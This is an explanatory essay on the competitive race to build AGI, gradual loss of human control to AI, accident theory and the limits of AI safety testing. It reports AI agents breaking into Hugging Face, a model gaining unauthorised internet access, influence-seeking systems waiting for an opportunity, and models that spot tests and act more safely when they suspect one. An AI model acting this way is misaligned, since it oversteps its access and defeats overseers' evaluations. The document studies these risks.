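In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team can't choose to stay out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) asks why firms would enter it at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition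 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the two main assumptions are that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI might cause a catastrophe that affects everyone.

If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

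Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe worth −20 to every firm. A firm that was certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if three others are already racing, it can expect −8 if it stays out, since the catastrophe would hit it anyway. Joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and raises its expected result to −6.5.

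This holds only if the fourth firm's entry doesn't make the race much more dangerous. If entering pushed the chance of catastrophe above about 47 percent, the firm would do better to stay out. A firm that thinks "they will build it anyway" therefore has to estimate how much its own entry would speed up the others.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are many firms, it also makes AGI more dangerous. But when there are few, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk, so limiting computing power could increase it. The researchers also find that mergers or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances.

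However, theory gives only shaky support for mergers. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three researchers, reached nearly the opposite result. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Both models imply that a second developer adds danger, but they differ on the effect of adding more developers after that.

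### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* and Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, both make the usual comparison between the AI race and a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested developer should race even if it is certain that everyone else will stop. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2022 that the AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If the winner loses control of its AI, it suffers too, so building the AI may not be in its interest.

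*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that credits Grace, models the race between two sides. A side gains W if it wins with an AI that stays under control, and loses W if the other side does. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose D. If neither side builds, nothing changes. When q is the chance of losing control, the expected value of building alone is (1 − q)W − qD, which is positive only if q is below W/(W + D).

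Suppose W is 10 and D is 90, so the dividing line is 10 percent. Suppose also that if both sides build, each is equally likely to win. The table shows one side's expected result below and above the dividing line.

| Chance of losing control | This side's choice | If the other side pauses | If the other side builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −14 |
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −26 |
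| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |

At 5 percent, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each side prefers to pause if the other will. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both build. Neither side would want to break an agreement to pause, but each needs to believe that the other will keep it.

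How much trust they need depends on the danger. If the chance of losing control is 20 percent, a side does better to pause as long as it sees less than a 56 percent chance that the other will build. At 12 percent, just above the line, that figure drops to 19 percent.

The post argues partly against Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety, who thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A country that holds back can't retaliate once its rival has won, so Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. The post answers that 50 percent is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than winning is good. But a reader pointed out that winning could be worth a great deal to someone who expects AI to cure ageing, which would raise the threshold.

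Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also opposes relying on a treaty, argued in 2024 that an agreement would be unstable because a side that fell even months behind might never catch up. In the model, the harm from losing affects how much the two sides have to trust each other, but not which game they are playing. If that harm is 30 instead of 10 in the 20 percent case, a side should pause only if it thinks the chance that the other will build is below 38 percent.

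A more serious problem for Grace's view is that the two sides may disagree about the danger. A developer that puts the chance of losing control at 2 percent will see building as its best choice whatever others do, and developers who expect a rival to build will build too. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said only that the chance is "not zero". The number of developers also matters. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one breaks it.

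Grace's argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to seek an agreement, but a much weaker one to stop alone while others build. In both halves of the table, a developer whose rival builds does better by building too.

### What the companies said and did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories know this pressure firsthand, but blaming it also excuses them for not slowing down.

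The companies' actions suggest that competitive pressure leaves them some room to slow down. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay and other measures, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

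So one company can stop for a time without waiting for its rivals. But these pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI paused after security failures that gave it its own reasons to stop. A company that leads by a few months can lose two weeks and still be ahead, but no company has tested whether it could stop for a year.

Amodei wants governments to extend restraint to all developers. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The November essay outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast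 AI can improve AI. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, and the government could block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still opposes a complete halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Altman supported the September proposal within hours. On the day of Amodei's second essay, eleven weeks after the first, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for companies to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. The companies had by then signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

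### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many firms that make small custom models can't. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks had told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to. He objected to relaxing competition law "so you can form a cartel".

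Sacks has a point about cartels, since an agreement among sellers to hold back a product can look much like price fixing and could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. But his advice doesn't solve the problem if the companies are in a race that none can safely leave on its own. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so telling rivals to agree while refusing them legal protection may leave them still racing.

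The cost argument depends on whom the rules cover. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a testing law that would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small custom models. But VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

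Criticism also comes from people who want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader set the pace.

A company's support for rules doesn't prove that its concern is sincere. Bueno de Mesquita points out that even a purely self-interested firm may want rules for everyone, because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Companies' responses to rules that would burden them are better evidence, and those responses have been mixed. Anthropic accepted evaluators before any law required them, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits.

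### The case for speed

Slowing down could also cause deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose delaying such cures by a year would kill five million people, and losing control of AI would kill all eight billion. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it causes, on average, if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than 1 in 1,600. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent will think a delay could easily achieve this, while someone who thinks the danger is negligible will see only the deaths the delay causes.

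The delay also has to be useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now expects an extra year or two to be very valuable. Slower AI development needn't delay cures by the same amount. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through approval, and reforming that process might save more time than would be lost by waiting a few more months for a better model.

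The other main argument for speed is that a less careful rival might win. Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. If he is right about China, an American pause would change who takes the risk without removing it, and could leave the most powerful systems in the hands of an authoritarian state. A pause would also slow an enormous investment by American companies. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

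A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to take precautions. In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where capabilities are public, a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. A developer that speeds up whenever its lead grows loses that benefit.

### What would change the incentives?

In a stag hunt, reliable information about what the other side is doing may be enough for cooperation. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could provide it, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Their usefulness depends on their access and independence, and Sacks has already questioned the independence of METR, one of the likely evaluators. They also need to be careful about what they reveal, because Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that confirming a rival's precautions could ease a race, while reporting that the rival is only just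 behind could make it worse.

Checking on another country is harder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds AI harder to control in every respect, partly because its civilian and military uses are inseparable and entry is cheap. The paper calls verification impossible, but that goes too far if even partial evidence can build enough trust for countries to cooperate in a stag hunt. The United States and China have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

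Laws can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a large enough penalty makes racing the worse choice whatever others do. But a law binds only developers within its jurisdiction. Laws also take time to pass, and Amodei warns that AI can change completely in the years Congress may need to act. A legal threshold based on computing power is only a proxy for danger, so developers would have a reason to build dangerous models just below it.

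Sacks would rather rely on liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product does. It works like the charge per unit that would have stopped the ten users of the commons, and it doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions are best. From 9 December 2026, the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software, so a victim needn't prove the maker was careless. Liability works best for harms a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected payment is only $10 billion. It might pay nothing if the catastrophe were bad enough to leave no court to order the payment.

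Companies could also bind themselves to going slower. In the Chicago model, a firm that does this convincingly leads its competitors to slow down too. The same thing happens in the two-team race with µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1. If one team commits to complete safety, the other's best reply is a safety level of about 0.90 instead of 0.75. The chance of disaster falls from 25 to about 5 percent, and expected payoffs rise from 0.375 each to 0.44 for the committed team and 0.51 for the other.

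The promise is hard to make binding because once the rival has raised its safety to 0.90, the committed team would gain by quietly cutting its own. A voluntary pledge does little to prevent this, and companies may also promise much less than they think is needed. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build the next, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

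## Could a long series of reasonable steps take control away from people?

The companies that build AI sell it to other companies, which also face competition. A bank or a factory that hands a task to AI usually has a good reason, because the AI does it faster, more cheaply or better. But with each task, people may also give up some skill, bargaining power or chance to object. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI replaces human participation in them. It can happen even if no machine disobeys and no government takes control to prevent a disaster.

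### A firm that automates one task at a time

Suppose a grocery wholesaler hands its work to AI in three steps over several years. The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars. The cost of going back is the firm's one-time expense for returning all the work it has automated so far to people.

| Work the AI takes over | Extra gain per year | Cost of going back | What makes it harder to undo |
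|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1 | 1 | The analysts leave |
| Purchasing | 2 | 8 | The buyers leave, and suppliers now bargain through software |
| Management | 3 | 50 | Nobody left at the firm has ever run it |

The finance director first replaces analysts with an AI that makes the firm's forecasts. Forecasts improve, less food spoils, and the firm could easily rehire a few analysts. The head of purchasing then notices that human buyers take a day to act on forecasts that the AI updates every minute. Letting the AI place the orders saves more money, but when the buyers leave, the firm loses their knowledge of which farmers are reliable. A few years later, managers are the slowest part of the firm, and the board replaces most of them with AI. On paper the board has as much power as before, since it can stop using the system at any time.

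Going back makes sense only if the system's yearly harm exceeds its yearly gain plus the yearly share of the cost of going back. If the owners look ten years ahead, the harm has to exceed $1.1 million a year after the first step, $3.8 million after the second and $11 million after the third. Suppose they discover after the third step that the AI manager is driving away loyal customers, at a cost of $10 million a year. Automation gains them $6 million a year, so they would be $4 million a year better off if they had never started. But going back would cost $5 million a year when spread over ten years, so they keep the system. If they had found the same problem after the second step, they would have gone back.

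As in the race between AI developers, competition can push a firm to keep handing decisions to AI even if it foresees the damage, because holding back alone could hurt it more. The wholesaler could keep a few experienced buyers at work as insurance, but their salaries are an easy expense to cut in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

### Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and influential version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano argues that machine learning helps institutions most with what they can measure, such as profit, reported crime and stated satisfaction, which are only proxies for what people care about. For example, trial and error can find ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because the result is easy to measure, but it is much less useful for helping that voter work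 out whether the candidate would bring about the kind of society they want.

At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and fix it. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to help fix them, and that AI is also pursuing something easy to measure. People do get richer for some time, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

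Christiano also describes a faster ending. Training favours systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Such systems might behave well until a war or a cyberattack gave them an opportunity, and then many could fail at once. He thought it very plausible that training would produce some of them by default, but he didn't know how common they would be. Both endings assume that researchers have failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

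The AI researcher Andrew Critch doubts that fixing individual systems would be enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines companies buying software that recommends business decisions. Companies that let the software manage their staff outpace the rest. Automated mining, construction and utility companies begin trading with one another, forming a "production web" that can eventually run without people. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court any harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies endanger them, they depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

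Critch tells the story several ways, all with the same ending. AI replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front and even if someone wanders off for a moment. He proposes reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving each system.

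It isn't obvious why these companies would stop serving their owners. An AI loyal to shareholders would warn them of the danger and spend the profits on what they wanted, including food. Critics of the story have made this objection and added that a very rich economy could support people at little cost. Suppose two groups of investors start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 5 percent of its returns on people and so grows at 95 percent of the first group's rate. By the time the first group's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the second group's share has fallen only from 50 to 39 percent.

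But if keeping people in charge slowed every decision enough that the second group grew at half the rate, its share would fall to 1 percent. The danger therefore depends less on the resources used to feed people than on the time spent waiting for them to decide. Critch imagines boards telling their AI managers to consult them less and less because rival boards have done the same. A reader of the post doubted that competition is so harsh, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel.

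### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have stayed roughly on people's side until now partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It puts more weight on institutions' need for people's labour and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society without it.

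Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American economic output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because other people gain by growing, shipping and serving it, and because the buyer also earns money by doing something useful. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer earn much from wages, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

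Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with more complex ones, but AI may be able to do the complex ones as well. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If the model is right, rising wages in the early years would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government raises 100 units of tax, 80 of them from wages, and its leaders could gain 2 units from a policy that makes workers 10% less productive. The policy would lose the government 8 units of tax, so the leaders would reject it. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax and only 5 units came from wages, the policy would lose the government just 0.5 units, and only voters or the leaders' own consciences could stop them from adopting it.

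Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less responsive to citizens. Norway is an important exception. It was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive the loss of some of the government's dependence on citizens that helped create them. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police can refuse. Automated police and armies would weaken that check on power, and better surveillance could let governments stop a protest before it began.

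Culture has depended on people too. An idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas themselves. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Conversations that users posted became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and it still relied heavily on people to spread.

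Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer and safer than ever but have little say in where society is going. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs because automated businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment and drugs that make people feel good might still be cheap.

### How a loss in one system spreads

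People usually count on one institution to correct another, as when a government regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on each other can also spread harm. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes. Companies that gain from replacing workers with AI could do the same, and the laws they won would make them richer and better able to lobby.

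A remedy that protects people in one area can also weaken their control in another. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. If the government also regulated AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they heard. People without wages might be far worse off without the payments, so these risks are mainly a reason to secure voting rights and independent courts before people need that income.

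Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic procedures and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control. Limiting AI means giving up something valuable, so companies and countries that evade the limits gain an advantage.

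They argue from economic reasoning and historical comparison, and don't estimate how likely the outcome is. But they quote Critch, who wrote in 2024 that there was a 50 percent chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. That number is a personal judgment, and few people who find the mechanism plausible would put the chance so high.

### How much have people handed over so far?

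Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on a company automating its own work. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90 percent, according to a stock-market filing covered in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Engineers were each adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

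AI's share of research is harder to measure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of its overall AI research and development in August, compared with under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the August work was done under human supervision.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that even the spring's eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company did not yet believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research. METR said in November that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

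How much people delegate to AI depends on who is using it. In 2025, Anthropic found that businesses using Claude through their own software handed it whole tasks in 77 percent of uses, compared with about half of uses on Claude's website. By November of that year, people on the website were again working with Claude more often than handing it whole tasks. A Stanford study described on Webull in August 2026 found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's answers. But the study covered conversations, in which a person is bound to take part.

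These figures don't measure control. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades without taking any decisions away from programmers. Claude could write all of the code and Anthropic's staff would still be in charge if they chose the goals, understood the results and could reject them. They could also lose control while still writing a fifth of the code themselves, if Claude wrote everything that mattered.

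Code review provides better evidence. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads the proposed changes. If engineers once had just enough time to read every line, and have the same amount of time now, they can read only one line in eight when there is eight times as much code. As with the wholesaler after its first step, a person is now the slowest part of the process. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." But Anthropic also estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

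People at Anthropic still make most of the decisions. The company showed its models the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

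To measure how much control people still have over an AI, researchers would need to know how often people overrule it, how much money it can spend without approval, and whether the organisation could still do its work without it. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A yearly drill in which a company worked for a week without AI would be informative, but few companies would want to pay for one.

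### Could people notice and turn back?

Governments have reversed many harmful practices, including the use of leaded petrol, and AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026. Democracies also have elections, newspapers and courts, which are meant to help people notice when something is going wrong. Because the process is gradual, people would have years to react, unlike in a sudden takeover.

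However, noticing would not be enough. The wholesaler's owners knew exactly what their system was costing them and still kept it. Christiano expects that some countries might "really put on the brakes" but would then fall behind economically and militarily. So the objection is strongest early on, while going back is easy, and for countries large enough to act alone.

AI could also strengthen people's influence. If every citizen had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could read each proposed law, explain how it would affect them and negotiate with other citizens' advisers. People often fail to cooperate because bargaining among millions is too slow, and AI could make it fast. The governments of a few large economies could stop most of what Critch describes, and they would have a strong motive to do so if honest advisers warned their leaders that they were heading for extinction.

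Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this, since they include such delegates among their remedies. But they reply that society as a whole can drift away from what people want even if each AI does what its user asks. An adviser also can't give users power they don't have. A brilliant lawyer is of limited help to a client with no rights, and people with no wages and a meaningless vote would be in much the same position. Loyal AI would therefore help most if people got it while they still had bargaining power.

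### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society slowly, as earlier technologies did. A review in Jotwell, a legal scholarship journal, explains their three stages with an example. Building a better language model is *invention*, using it to make a legal research tool is *innovation*, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is *diffusion*. Invention can be very fast while diffusion takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work.

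They also expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that disagrees with them. On this view, the engineer who reviews Claude's code has moved to a new kind of work without losing influence. Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that some widely predicted dangers, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, have not materialised.

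Diffusion can be fast. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude's share of the company's code went from almost nothing to more than 80 percent in about fifteen months. But a company that makes AI, employs experts in it and works mostly in software is an especially easy case, and a hospital or a court will take much longer. Slow diffusion doesn't remove the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it gives people more time to build safeguards, if they use it.

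A lasting halt in technical progress would matter more, because people would keep their bargaining power if AI stopped improving while it still depended on them for some essential work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and has so far seen no slowdown in anything it can measure.

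### No known precedent

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024), written mainly by Katja Grace, accepts that AI could make harmful competition worse. For example, shoppers are too busy to compare every price, so a company can charge slightly more and treat its workers well. AI tools that always found the lowest price would remove that slack. But AI Impacts points out that worse competition isn't necessarily an existential threat, and that it knows of no case where such competition has led to so bad an outcome. AI might also reduce harmful competition, for instance by giving rivals better information about who is ahead. That benefit is uncertain, because better information often made things worse in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

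The lack of a precedent is a good reason to doubt high estimates such as Critch's. People have competed destructively for thousands of years, and their societies have recovered or others have replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that every one of those societies needed people. A ruler or company that ruined its people lost its workers and soldiers, which limited the damage. If AI removes that limit, history is much less reassuring, though it doesn't follow that catastrophe is likely.

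The disagreement therefore comes down to whether people keep their influence over institutions mainly because those institutions need them. If so, votes, property and loyal AI advisers will all weaken once institutions no longer need people. Otherwise, these protections can last indefinitely, as long as people secure them in time.

There is some historical evidence for each side. England's landowners began the industrial revolution rich and powerful, and still lost much of their power to factory owners, so property alone didn't protect them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have a great deal of political influence in many democracies. But the workers around them are often their own children and expect to draw a pension one day. An AI workforce would have no such ties to the people it supported unless someone managed to build them in.

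## Why are such outcomes hard to foresee?

People would eventually learn who was right in that disagreement, but they might learn it only after losing the power to act on it. To act in time, they would need to foresee the outcome, which is often difficult. Merton's 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* gave five reasons why deliberate actions have unexpected results.

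People often act in ignorance, because an outcome depends on more circumstances than they can check beforehand. They also make errors, commonly by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore what comes after it, or feel that their values require an action whatever its consequences. Merton illustrated this last cause with the sociologist Max Weber's account of ascetic Protestants, who grew wealthy by working hard and saving, which weakened their asceticism. Finally, a public prediction can change what people do. Marx's prediction that workers would grow poorer encouraged them to organise, and their unions then made it less accurate.

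More knowledge would help mainly with ignorance and error. Mao had Zhu Xi's warning about killing sparrows, and AI developers openly describe the dangers of their own race, yet both went ahead. A prediction can also come true because people believe it. In a stag hunt between two AI developers, each builds if it expects the other to, so a confident forecast of a race could help start one.

### Small faults in connected systems

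After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some disasters begin with trivial faults. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) attributes them to two features of the systems involved. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to stop it.

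The extracts from Perrow in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022) include the case of a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, which some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The water the crew sprayed on the fire spread the oil.

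Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

The software store in the Hugging Face incident resembles the tanker's pump room because it connected agents that were supposed to work alone. The resemblance is partial, since some OpenAI staff already knew of the connection.

Adding safeguards can make things worse. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl, according to Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents*. Backups can also fail together. Suppose a company has two monitors that each miss 1 attack in 100. If they miss attacks independently, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But if they are copies of one model and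 miss the same attacks, 1 in 100 still gets past both.

Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. Other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous systems every day with very few failures. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving deck close to fuel and bombs. Nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months, so almost everyone is always teaching or learning. Even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must halt flights if they see a danger, and officers don't punish anyone who turns out to be wrong.

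Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They argue that the organisations described as highly reliable aren't tightly coupled. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. These organisations also understand their technology almost completely. The space shuttle, by contrast, had a little over 4,000 components in the most critical category, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that let it fly with unresolved problems.

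AI developers are closer to NASA's position than to the Navy's, since they can't fully explain why their models behave as they do, and experience with one model can become outdated when a new one arrives. But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Designers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its connections.

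### What a clean test can show

Most tests of AI cover one model at a time, but the setting can change what a model does. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's games until it faced a deadline. Each change to GPT-4o looked good on its own. Even a test in the right setting can miss a rare failure.

Suppose a system fails once in every 10,000 runs, on average. It has about a 90 percent chance (0.9999^1,000) of completing 1,000 test runs without failing. If people then use it a million times, they can expect about 100 failures. The developer would need about 30,000 test runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

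Completing 1,000 test runs without a failure rules out much less than it seems to. A system that fails 3 times in 1,000 on average has a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 runs, and would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Groups of agents are even harder to test. If a failure appears only when 1,000 agents interact, each run needs 1,000 agents, and 1,000 runs need a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn more from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a tiny chance of complying, and the researchers can often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to words, without waiting for it to comply. They found that the highest chance among a set of requests grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

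As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 1,000,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The number of zeros in the attempts has fallen by a third, from six to four. In their method, it keeps falling by about a third with each tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

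Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to help decide where to look, but such a forecast could predict 100 failures when there would be 1,000. The forecasts also assume that real requests resemble the test requests, and they cover only how one model responds to one request, not failures that arise when agents interact.

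Developers can also search for rare behaviour directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to produce realistic examples of another model's unwanted behaviour. No earlier method did better than simply running the original model many times, collecting real examples of the behaviour, and training on them. When a failure is very rare, collecting the examples takes most of the compute.

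### Models that recognise a test

The sampling arithmetic assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is doubtful if the system can tell the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

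Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, examined the models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. They did so in 19 percent of cases when they gave a single answer and in 6 percent when they controlled the robot step by step. When one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent when it didn't.

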